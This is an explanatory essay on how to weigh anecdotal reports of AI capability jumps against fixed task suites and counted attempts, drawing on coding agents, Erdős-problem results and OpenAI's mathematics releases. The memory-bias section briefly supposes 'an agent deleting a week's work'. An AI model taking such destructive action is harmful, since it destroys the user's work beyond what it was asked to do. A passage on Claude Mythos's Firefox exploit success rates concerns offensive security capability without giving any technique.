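# Anecdotal reports of AI capability jumps, and how to test them with fixed tasks and track records

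## What a report of a capability jump claims

An anecdotal report about AI is an account of what an AI system did for someone, on tasks that nobody fixed in advance and without a count of the attempts. People write such reports after most product releases from the large AI companies, often saying that something that used to fail now works. Some go further and claim a capability jump, which is a larger rise in what AI systems can do than the earlier trend predicts. AI progress in 2026 has been very fast, and some of the reported jumps were real. But how much a single report establishes depends first on what its author claims.

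Most of the well-known reports are about programming, and a few terms recur in them. A model is the neural network itself, which takes in text and produces text or code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 are models. A release is when a company makes a new model available to users. A coding agent is a system in which a model writes code, tools run and test it, and the model sees its errors and tries again. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, files, instructions and repeated attempts. Anthropic's harness for programmers is Claude Code, and OpenAI's is Codex. People who praise or criticize "Claude" are usually describing a model and a harness together.

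### The November 2025 reports

In late February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, posted that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He allowed for "a number of asterisks" but insisted that the change had come specifically in December and "not gradually". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the post on his weblog.

The case is unusually well documented because Karpathy had publicly stated nearly the opposite view four months earlier. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about ten years. He was comparing them to an employee or intern one might hire, and Willison (2025) pointed out at the time that his own definition of an agent was different. Karpathy's complaint came from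 writing nanochat, some 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from scratch, which he had just finished almost entirely by hand. He had tried the Claude and Codex agents on it "a few times" and found them "net unhelpful", according to Gizmodo's *Even the inventor of vibe coding says vibe coding can't cut it*. One problem was that nanochat coordinates eight graphics processors through a custom routine, and the models kept suggesting the standard component he had deliberately left out. But in the same interview he called the agents extremely impressive, said he used them daily, and credited AI models with helping him write boilerplate and rewrite one component in Rust, a language he knew less well.

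Karpathy's view then changed in stages. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quotes a late-December post in which he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and blamed his own failure to string together what had become available over roughly the past year. In January he reported that his coding had gone from about 80% manual and 20% through agents in November to the reverse in December. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" but still advised watching them closely for conceptual errors.

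Other programmers dated the jump to November. In early January, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point. In May, Martin Fowler (2026) named the same month and models in *November Inflection*, giving most of the credit to Opus 4.5 running inside Claude Code. LeadDev quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who placed the tipping point across the November and December releases.

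These accounts agree that the systems improved, but agree less on the details. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, but Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* describes an improvement felt only weeks later, and suggests that a small product change may have caused it or the impression of it. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, describes one large improvement in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. Willison changed which OpenAI model he credited with the inflection, naming GPT-5.1 by September in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*. He and Fowler both mention that the Christmas break gave busy programmers time to play with the new tools. The month when people noticed a change may therefore differ from the month when the systems changed.

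### Existence, rate and trend

"It just works now" can mean that the system did the task at least once (an existence claim), that it usually does the task (a rate claim), or that it improved faster than its predecessors had been improving (a trend claim). Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, because good evidence for one may be almost no evidence for another.

One success is enough to support an existence claim, provided that someone can inspect the result and knows how much help the human gave. In a February post, Karpathy described asking an agent in plain English for a dashboard to analyse video, which it delivered after thirty minutes of solving problems alone. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports his estimate that theّ same project would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. Boris Cherny, who created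 Claude Code and had an interest in promoting it, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that he had landed 259 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) in thirty days, and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. This establishes that the agent could do such work, but not how often it failed, because Cherny counted only what he landed and gave no figure for what he threw away.

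A rate claim needs a denominator, the number of attempts that produced the reported successes. It also needs a description of the tasks, since the success rate on easy tasks is a poor guide to the rate on hard ones. Karpathy's 80% is the share of his own work that he chose to hand over to agents, which reflects his confidence in them but isn't a success rate. The same is true of the estimate on Cook's blog that agents had helped with 20% of the writer's coding effort in August and about 60% by the time of the post.

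A success rate can badly mislead if the report doesn't say which tasks it covers. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems, uses a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that, by METR's internal rule of thumb, a model completes a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon every time, a third some of the time and a third never. Two programmers will therefore honestly give opposite reports about the same model if one's daily work falls among the tasks it always completes and the other's among those it never does. Whether agents "work" on a kind of task also depends on the probability of success a person has in mind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* contains a forecast that, at the end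 of 2026, the 50% time horizon for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas will be years or decades, while the 90% horizon will be more like hours or days.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of those tasks solved. The score applies to a model under particular settings, including the effort level, which controls how much computation the model spends on a request. In November 2025 OpenAI published two scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs: 76.5% at the "high" effort level and 77.9% at "xhigh". According to Willison, the best competitor scored 77.2%, so OpenAI's model ranked first at "xhigh" but not at "high". Few people who report a jump mention which effort level they used.

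A claim about a trend requires the most evidence. Suppose a new model solves 65% of some set of tasks. This continues a trend if its three predecessors solved 20%, 35% and 50%, but breaks one if they solved 46%, 48% and 50%. A user who remembers only the previous model sees a step from 50% to 65% in both cases and can't tell them apart. Evidence of a break therefore has to include enough earlier releases, measured on the same tasks in the same way, to show how much results normally scatter around the trend. Fixed task suites are meant to provide this evidence. Each is a set of tasks and grading rules that someone freezes in advance and reruns on each new model.

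Willison has kept a small fixed test for a couple of years, half as a joke. He asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and he readily admits that one can learn little from it. In November 2025, the two models he credits with the inflection, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both drew broken bicycles, and he thought GPT-5.1's early attempts were worse than GPT-5's. A drawing judged by eye is poor evidence about coding, but the request stayed the same from one model to the next, unlike the coding projects.

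A claim about a trend calls for a series of measurements, such as METR's time horizons. A commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* analyzed these with a Quandt likelihood ratio test, which tries every possible date for a break, keeps the strongest candidate and sets a stricter threshold to allow for the search. The test found a break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, where the doubling time of the time horizon fell from about eight months to about five (p ≈ 0.03). It found no later break. In December 2025, when the comment was written, there was too little data to tell whether the November reports were right.

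Karpathy's February sentence combines two of these kinds of claim. "Basically didn't work before December and basically work since" is a pair of rate claims, one for each side of a date. "Not gradually" is a trend claim, which the pair of rates doesn't imply. Agents that improve steadily will at some point go from failing on most of a person's tasks to succeeding on most of them, and the change may well feel abrupt to that person. Willison is more careful in his January note, where he describes models getting "incrementally better" until they cross an invisible line and many harder problems become solvable. On that account, the models' usefulness jumped, though the models themselves may have improved gradually. Karpathy's December post, which mentions a year's worth of tools he had failed to master, also fits gradual change better than a break in one month.

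The rate claims are also weak because the meaning of "work" changed between October and February. In October Karpathy wanted something like an employee, and his main example was nanochat. In February he was praising agents for large tasks carried out under human direction. *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), a post on the commentary blog gu-log, reports that agents were still failing that month at the open-ended job of improving nanochat, and that his two attempts to have models run experiments on it automatically had basically not worked. Agents therefore still fell short of his October standard in February, though they had already partly met the February standard in October. A programmer who hands over most of his work within a few weeks has still learned something about the tools, and the 80/20 reversal is better evidence than most people offer. But it shows only that agents became much more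 useful to him, which is a weaker claim than the one he made.

In November 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) listed the coding agents of November 2025, the arrival in the summer of models that could grind through almost any clearly defined goal, and a leap in 3D modelling and game design in the autumn. Willison was still deciding whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was a fourth jump or "just another incremental improvement". Three jumps in a year begin to look like the usual pace of progress, and without a stated trend to compare against, it's hard to see what could have settled whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth.

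### What forecasters do with the reports

The distinction between a rate and a trend matters partly because forecasts depend on it. Many forecasts of advanced AI extrapolate METR's time horizon, and small changes in the assumed doubling time can move the result by a year or more. For example, going from a 50% time horizon of five hours, roughly METR's figure for Opus 4.5, to one working year, or about 2,000 hours, requires a 400-fold increase, which is between eight and nine doublings. That would take about four years with a doubling time of 5.5 months, and a little under three with a doubling time of four months.

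The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains such a revision. The group forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The new doubling times were based on METR's measurements, but Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because of the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6, which is close to relying on an anecdotal report.

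Even a temporary break from the trend can permanently bring forward the dates at which AI reaches given capabilities. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, then returned to the older pace of doubling every seven months, they would be about ten times longer than if the pace had never changed. That is a gain of about two years of progress at the older pace. Forecasters therefore have good reason to look for breaks and to want to hear of them early, when anecdotes may be the only evidence.

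Anecdotes can also make AI seem less capable than it is. By Wiblin's reckoning, GPT-5 was on the existing trend when it came out in 2025, but the public saw it as a flop. He spent the following months preparing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, and the mood reversed as he was finishing it. Karpathy's trouble with nanochat also influenced forecasts. In October, Patel suggested that agents' weakness on original code bore on how soon AI could automate AI research, and Karpathy agreed that this was part of why he expected progress to take longer. Such reports continued after the November releases. Another commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* described asking Claude Code with Opus 4.5 to add a feature that restored a user's session after a lost connection. The agent put the right change in its plan but left it out of the code, and had to be prompted to reread the plan. The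 commenter concluded that Opus 4.5 couldn't follow a simple plan on a mid-sized codebase, which is a claim about how often it fails, based on one afternoon's work on one feature.

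## How successes are selected before anyone reads about them

Before a post about a new model reaches a reader, someone has decided to try the model, picked a task, kept one result out of perhaps several, and chosen to post it. Other people have then shared the post. Successes are usually more likely than failures to get through each step, so the posts that readers see can make a model look far better than it is on average, even if no one has lied. In mathematics, several AI developers have published how many problems they tried, so readers can see what share were solved.

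### Who tries a new model, and on what

Many of the people who try a new model in its first days are enthusiasts, and many have a problem in mind that they think it may be able to solve, so they aren't a random sample of its users. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* describes a user named Somani, who found GPT-5.2 "anecdotally more skilled at mathematical reasoning than previous iterations". Somani went through an online archive of more than 1,000 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which have become a popular test for AI.

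The more people try, the likelier it is that somebody succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a success rate of 1% and 300 users, this comes to 95%. Someone will almost certainly have a success to report, although the model fails 99 times in 100. At a success rate of 20% the chance would be practically 100%, so hearing of one success barely helps a reader to tell a 20% model from a 1% model. (The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one claim than under the other, is only about 1.05.)

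By the same formula, a jump can appear even when the model has not improved. Suppose 300 people each tried the previous model once, and it succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least one of them succeeded was 26%, and with a new model that succeeds 1% of the time, it rises to 95%. A first success is then fair evidence of a tenfold improvement. But the chance also rises from 26% to 95% if the success rate was 1% all along and the number of people trying grew from 30 to 300.

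In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website, the main catalogue of these problems, still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that attention to the site then rose sharply. When solutions began to appear around the turn of the year, the models had improved and more people were using them on the listed problems, so the number of solved problems doesn't show how much each change contributed.

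People also choose tasks on which they expect the model to do well. This can distort experiments too. In a METR study, for example, some developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Anyone hoping to solve an open problem will sensibly start with the easiest ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the Erdős solutions of January 2026 are generally considered low-hanging fruit. Problem 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. Problem 397 matched a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A problem can stay open for decades because few people have looked at it, so its age doesn't necessarily show that it is hard.

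Epoch AI, a research organisation, selected in the opposite direction when it built a benchmark of 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems that looked hardest and most interesting. It admitted a problem only if a human solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. A model could solve dozens of other problems on Bloom's site and none of these 68, and the report "AI solves Erdős problems" would still be true.

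### Which results people keep, post and share

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a user can make the same request several times and keep the best result. If each run succeeds 20% of the time, five runs produce at least one success 67% of the time. This assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, five runs per task still solve only a fifth. Retrying helps on tasks the model solves only some of the time, and a report of success on one of these can mislead badly if it omits the number of runs.

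Careful researchers also sometimes replace one run with another. When five mathematicians graded the Google DeepMind team's first answer to Erdős problem 1051, four accepted it and one thought a key step lacked rigour. The graders couldn't settle the matter, so Feng and colleagues printed the answer from a different run. They explained the substitution in a footnote and promised to release both outputs, which few people posting on social media would think to do.

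Next comes the decision to post. Let a be the chance that a user posts about a success, and b the chance that a user posts about a failure. The share of posts that are positive is then

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of 1,000 attempts, and users post 10% of the successes and 1% of the failures. They would post about 20 of the 200 successes and 8 of the 800 failures, so 71% of the posts would be positive. A reader would naturally conclude that the model usually works, even though it fails 80% of the time.

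If a new model raises the success rate from 20% to 25%, the positive share of posts rises from 71% to 77%. The model succeeds a quarter more often, which is a substantial gain, but the feed looks much the same. A reader who did notice the difference could not safely credit it to the model, because the positive share would have risen by the same amount if the success rate had stayed at 20% and users had posted 0.75% of their failures instead of 1%. The excitement of a release week could easily change people's posting habits by that much.

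The table gives the positive share for a range of success rates. The values of a and b are illustrative, since only their ratio matters.

| Success rate | Positive share if users post successes ten times as readily | Positive share if users post failures ten times as readily |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 53% | 1% |
| 20% | 71% | 2% |
| 25% | 77% | 3% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 75% | 97% | 23% |
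| 95% | 99.5% | 66% |

When users post successes more readily than failures, the positive share of posts rises fastest while the model is still bad. If the success rate rises from 2% to 10%, the positive share rises from 17% to 53%, so readers see posts change from mostly complaints to mostly praise, although the model still fails nine times in ten. A later rise in the success rate from 50% to 75% is a much bigger absolute gain, but it adds only six points to the positive share.

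Sharing then selects for successes again. The formula multiplies the true odds of success, p/(1 − p), by a/b, and each further filter multiplies the result again, so several mild preferences in a row can skew what people see as much as one strong preference. At a 20% success rate, the true odds are 1 to 4, and posting turns them into 2.5 to 1. If each post about a success then reaches three times as many readers as a post about a failure, the odds become 7.5 to 1, and 88% of what people see is positive.

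### One-prompt demonstrations

The posts that spread best are often demonstrations that anyone can judge at a glance. Mehta (2026) writes in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* that his feed was full of the same five demonstrations within an hour of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. People had the model recreate Minecraft from one prompt, paint itself in Microsoft Paint, draw a game controller, simulate a ball bouncing inside a rotating box, and draw a pelican riding a bicycle, which is Willison's old joke test. Mehta calls these "demo-benchmarks".

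As with the pelican, people at least give model after model the same task, in this case building a Minecraft clone. But nobody fixes the wording of the prompt or the standard for success, and viewers don't know how many clones the poster threw away. Public code for Minecraft-like games is plentiful, so a good clone is weak evidence that the model could build a game unlike any in its training data. Developers also have good reason to prepare for a demonstration that people expect after each release.

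A single game clone shows only that the model can succeed at least once. If the poster publishes the exact prompt and settings, other people can run the prompt twenty times and count the working games, which would give a success rate for that one task at little cost.

### Mathematics with and without a denominator

Announcements by AI companies go through the same filters, though a company's staff do the choosing. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version of Astra. The company had looked for problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and it put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A geometry result from May had met the same objection. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's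 latest headlines*, Marcus reprinted the complaint that "we have a numerator but not a denominator".

theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, soon passed on a rumour from San Francisco that the team had tried something like 500 problems to get its ten results, which would make the success rate about 2%. This is hearsay. If it is true, and the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI would have spent up to $100,000 for every problem solved, fifty times the advertised price, though the proofs would be worth just as much.

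OpenAI did say how many problems it had given the model for its much larger release of 6 October. The number was about 4,000, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (Jacobs, 2026). *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes 722 papers reporting progress on 372 problems, so the success rate is about 9% if any progress counts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. The success rate is about 6% if only complete solutions count.

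The day after the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that "we know nothing about the failure rate". He was right to ask, but the overall failure rate on the 4,000 problems was roughly 91%. That average doesn't show how the rate varies with a problem's difficulty or field, and it depends heavily on which problems OpenAI put on the list. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had cited a rate of 45%. The same model can produce both figures if one set of problems is harder than the other.

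Repeated tries are less of a worry here than with a viral demonstration. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. If the failed attempts used as much computation, each reported result took the equivalent of about 32 hours, including failures, which is still very little for an open problem. One of the most striking results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, came from outside the standard procedure, so neither the 9% figure nor the three-hour estimate applies to it.

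The company withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. Removing them hardly changes the success rate. The failures on some 3,600 other problems don't weaken the remaining proofs, many of which a computer has checked line by line. The number of problems attempted hardly matters to someone who wanted one of the 372 results, but it does matter to someone choosing the next problem, who should expect the model to fail on most problems like those on OpenAI's list.

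Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems shows how much the success rate can depend on what counts as a success. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers and judged 212 potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a misread version of the problem, often a trivial one, which left 13 that addressed the question Erdős meant to ask.

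Only four of these 13 answers were new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. Aletheia had found five of the others in the existing literature, and had worked out correct solutions to the remaining four that people later found were already published. The success rate for the same week of work can therefore differ by a factor of more than fifty, depending on how it is calculated.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
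|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answer | 63 | 200 graded answers | 31.5% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 700 problems | 1.9% |
| New solution, in whole or part | 4 | 700 problems | 0.6% |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against using 13 out of 700 as a plain success rate, even though it looks more like one than the others do. The 13 include solutions that the agent looked up, and the 700 are problems labeled "open" on a website, some of which mathematicians had solved long before. No human graded the 488 answers that Aletheia itself rejected, so the true number of correct answers may be higher than 13.

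Feng and colleagues had counted nine new solutions before they finished searching the literature. A group in a hurry could have announced nine newly solved Erdős problems in good faith, and others made that kind of mistake at the time. Problem 333 briefly drew attention on social media as solved by GPT-5.2 Pro, until Feng and colleagues pointed out that the solution was already in the literature. On the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, they gave their failures a prominent place in the paper. They argue that evidence for AI "accelerating science" is often one-sided, because it includes the cases where AI saved time but omits the hours people spend checking wrong answers and looking for earlier proofs. In their project, people had to grade about 15 answers for each useful one.

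Other developers have published counts too. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that extracts open questions from research papers and searches for proofs without human guidance. In 3,800 attempts it found "a few hundred" solutions, which suggests a success rate between 5% and 10%, though people still need to assess its answers. Four confirmed solutions answered questions from papers accepted at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

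It's better still if outsiders choose the set of problems. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a challenge that gave AI systems a week to solve ten research-level problems the mathematicians had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten, so it couldn't leave out the hard ones. The company first thought six answers were right, then withdrew one, leaving at least five that were probably correct, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. Ten problems is a small sample, and five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The result also can't be compared with October's 9%, because humans had already solved every First Proof problem, while an open problem may have no proof that anyone could find.

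Task selection can't explain a success if people named the task in advance. In November 2026 Claude, working with Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that until then one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that this was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. The number of other problems Claude had failed to solve doesn't matter here, because nobody chose this one after seeing the result.

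The difficulty of the solved problems is also evidence of progress, however many problems were attempted. Google DeepMind's experts judged that none of Aletheia's four new solutions would have made a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. Within a year, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Picking easy problems can't explain that difference.

### The Firefox exploits of Claude Mythos

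A success rate can mislead even when the number of attempts is reported, if a few easy cases account for most of the successes. Critics raised this problem in a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rob Wiblin wrote that the previous model, Opus 4.6, could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a serious attack 1% of the time, and that Mythos could do so 72% of the time. Critics replied that Anthropic had used a test harness that imitated Firefox 147 but lacked critical defences, and that nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

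Both figures describe the same model. The 72% is a share of attempts, not of Firefox bugs. Mythos could reuse the two bugs it used most across attempts, so the figure is a poor guide to how many different bugs it could exploit. Its training data may also have included discussion of those two bugs, since fixes to Firefox are public.

But the critics' 4.4% figure has limits too. Opus 4.6 took the same test with the two bugs in place and almost always failed, so the rise from 1% to 72% is good evidence that Mythos was much better at this task. Comparing 4.4% with 1% would be unfair to Mythos, because only Mythos would have lost its best options. A real attacker can also choose the weakest point and needs only one, so the 72% is more relevant to whether Mythos could attack a program with one badly exposed flaw. The 4.4% is a better guide to how it would do against a program whose easiest flaws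 someone has already fixed, though a browser with all its defences in place would be harder still.

### When failures spread instead

Selection can just as easily favor failures. People enjoy seeing an AI make an absurd mistake, and once a task has become routine, hardly anyone posts that the model did it again. In the formula, b is then larger than a. The last column of the table of success rates shows that if users post failures ten times as readily as successes, 77% of the posts about a model that succeeds three times in four are negative.

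News coverage can have a similar slant. Retraction Watch, which exists to report on withdrawn papers, focused its story about OpenAI's October release on three withdrawals. Its headline also gave the total of 722 papers, so readers could see that OpenAI had withdrawn 0.4% of them. Screenshots of a chatbot's blunder seldom come with such a total. If a model makes a certain ridiculous mistake once in 10,000 conversations on average, there is a 95% chance that it will make the mistake at least once in 30,000 conversations. That is the same as the chance of at least one success among 300 users of the 1% model.

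Posting habits may also change as a model improves, and the share of positive posts can then fall even though the model is better. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on some task, and users, still impressed, post 10% of the successes and 1% of the failures. About 91% of the posts are positive. A year later, its successor succeeds 95% of the time. Users now expect success and post only 0.1% of the successes, but failures surprise and annoy them, so they post 5% of those. The positive share drops to 28%. Anyone following the posts would think the model had become much worse, although its failure rate had fallen from 50% to 5%.

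## Recency, expectation and the gap between felt and measured gains

People who report their experiences honestly can still misjudge how much better a new model is than the last one. They usually compare it with their memory of the old model's results, and they know which model is new and expect it to be better. Psychologists studied both problems long before people compared AI models. More recently, experiments with programmers have measured the gap between how much time they think they save and how much they actually save.

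### What people remember of the old model

In 1962 the psychologist Bennet Murdock gave lists of words to students (103 of them, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*) and asked them to recall as many words as they could, in any order. They remembered the words near the end of a list best (the recency effect), and the first few somewhat better than those in the middle (the primacy effect). People compare AI models over months rather than seconds, but *Serial Position Functions in General Knowledge* cites studies that found such effects in series lasting weeks and even years.

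A programmer comparing a new model with its predecessor will therefore tend to remember last week's sessions with the new model better than the spring's sessions with the old one. The comparison is then between many detailed memories and a few vague ones. This alone doesn't favour the new model, because its failures are also easier to remember. But if the primacy effect also holds, the programmer's first attempts with the old model will be overrepresented among the few memories of it. Some of those attempts probably went badly because the programmer was still learning how to use the model, and the programmer already had that experience when starting with the new one.

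In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something else makes examples memorable. In one experiment, they played people a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. People asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people were asked whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

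A new model's first success at a task that earlier models failed is easy to remember, much like a famous name. A programmer will easily remember the evening when an agent built a whole application, but not the forty small edits that the old model got right. Asked how often each model succeeds, the programmer may well overestimate the new one and underestimate the old one. A spectacular failure, such as an agent deleting a week's work, can have the opposite effect.

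A proper comparison requires four numbers, the successes and failures of each model. In several studies cited by Tversky and Kahneman, people judging whether a symptom was connected with a disease relied on how often the two occurred together and paid little attention to cases where either was absent. Someone who judges models this way will think mainly of the new model's successes. The invented figures below show how this can go wrong.

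| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, one month | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Old model, several months | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Twelve good results in a month can feel like a jump, even though the two models did equally well. The feeling will be stronger if people already expect new models to solve hard problems. Tversky and Kahneman also describe research on "illusory correlation", in which people overestimated how often two things that seemed to belong together had appeared together. In one experiment, people who looked at patients' drawings and diagnoses saw links that fitted popular belief, and kept seeing them even when the true correlation was negative.

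The same habits can also make people miss progress. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study which found that people who managed property on flood plains worried about floods only up to the size of those they had recently seen. A programmer who gave up on coding agents after a bad week in 2025 may likewise judge them by that week, and report stagnation without having tried a later model.

### Willison's accidental comparison

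People's memories are also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one had expected it all along. Once a model becomes known as a breakthrough, its users may remember being impressed at once, even if it took them weeks to be convinced. The jump would then seem more sudden than it was, and they would remember it as happening closer to the release. Notes written at the time, such as those Willison published, are the best protection against this.

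*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) records first impressions of the model, posted on 24 November, the day Anthropic released it. Willison had used a preview inside Claude Code over the weekend to prepare a new version of his database software, sqlite-utils. Opus 4.5 did most of the work on 20 sets of changes to 39 files, including several large reorganisations of the code. The preview expired at 8pm on Sunday, with a few issues still to fix. Willison went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, to his surprise, "kept on working at the same pace".

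Yet by 4 January Willison was calling November an inflection point, with Opus 4.5 as one of the two models responsible.

The weekend may be better evidence than the January verdict, because the same person worked on the same project with the same harness and didn't choose when to switch. He reached the January verdict after six weeks in which many other programmers had been praising the new models, and after a holiday in which he had time to play with them. He also slightly misremembered the period. His January note places GPT-5.2 in November, but OpenAI released it in December.

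Willison gave a different explanation at the time. He thought the new model might well be better, but couldn't say with confidence that his tasks could show it. He used to keep a collection of tasks that the best models couldn't quite do, but admitted that newer models had solved them one by one and he hadn't replaced them. The weekend had other weaknesses as a test. Opus 4.5 had already done much of the large-scale work, so the issues left for Sonnet 4.5 may have been easier. His pace may have depended on how quickly he could read and approve the code, whichever model wrote it. And "the same pace" was an impression, since he doesn't mention timing anything.

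A rough calculation shows how much evidence the weekend provides. Suppose that five issues remained, and that 5% of his tasks were ones that Opus 4.5 could do and Sonnet 4.5 couldn't. The chance that none of the five was such a task is 0.95^5, or 77%. If the models were equally good, the chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the models being equal is only 1.3, so noticing no difference is almost no evidence against an improvement of this size. But if Opus 4.5 could do an extra 30% of his tasks, the chance would be 17% and the ratio would be about 6.

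The weekend is therefore moderate evidence against a large gain on Willison's ordinary work, but hardly any evidence against a gain on a small share of hard tasks. The January note describes the second kind of gain, with "much harder coding problems" becoming possible. If he gave the new model 200 tasks over the following six weeks, he would have seen a gain on 5% of tasks about ten times, so both of his impressions could be correct. They still wouldn't show that the November improvement was larger than usual, because he made no such comparison for earlier releases.

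### What people expect of the new model

Willison knew which model he was using, as does nearly everyone who compares models. Medical researchers address this problem by giving some patients a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of believing in it. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) did something similar with an AI that didn't exist in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*.

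Participants in the study solved word puzzles. One group heard that an AI would use a webcam to estimate their stress from heart rate and facial expression, then choose puzzles to suit. A second group heard that the system would adjust the difficulty according to their errors, and a control group heard that the puzzles would not be adjusted. In fact, everyone received the same 20 puzzles in random order.

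In this first experiment, with 255 people after exclusions, the error-based story led people to expect better results than the control group did, and to rate their own performance higher afterwards. The webcam story didn't significantly change either rating. But people told either story were more likely than the control group to agree that the puzzles had adapted well, although the puzzles hadn't adapted at all. In a second experiment, 100 people each solved puzzles with and without the imaginary webcam system, much as a user might try two models in turn. They rated their performance higher when they thought the AI was helping. Neither experiment found a significant effect on the number of errors.

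Later studies disagree about how far the effect goes. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people who believed they had an AI's help did better and responded faster, even when the experimenters had told them it would perform poorly. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a study of computer input devices, supposed AI support raised people's expectations but changed neither their measured performance nor their own rating of it. When expectation does improve someone's work, the time saved is real, but they might have saved it with the old model under a new name.

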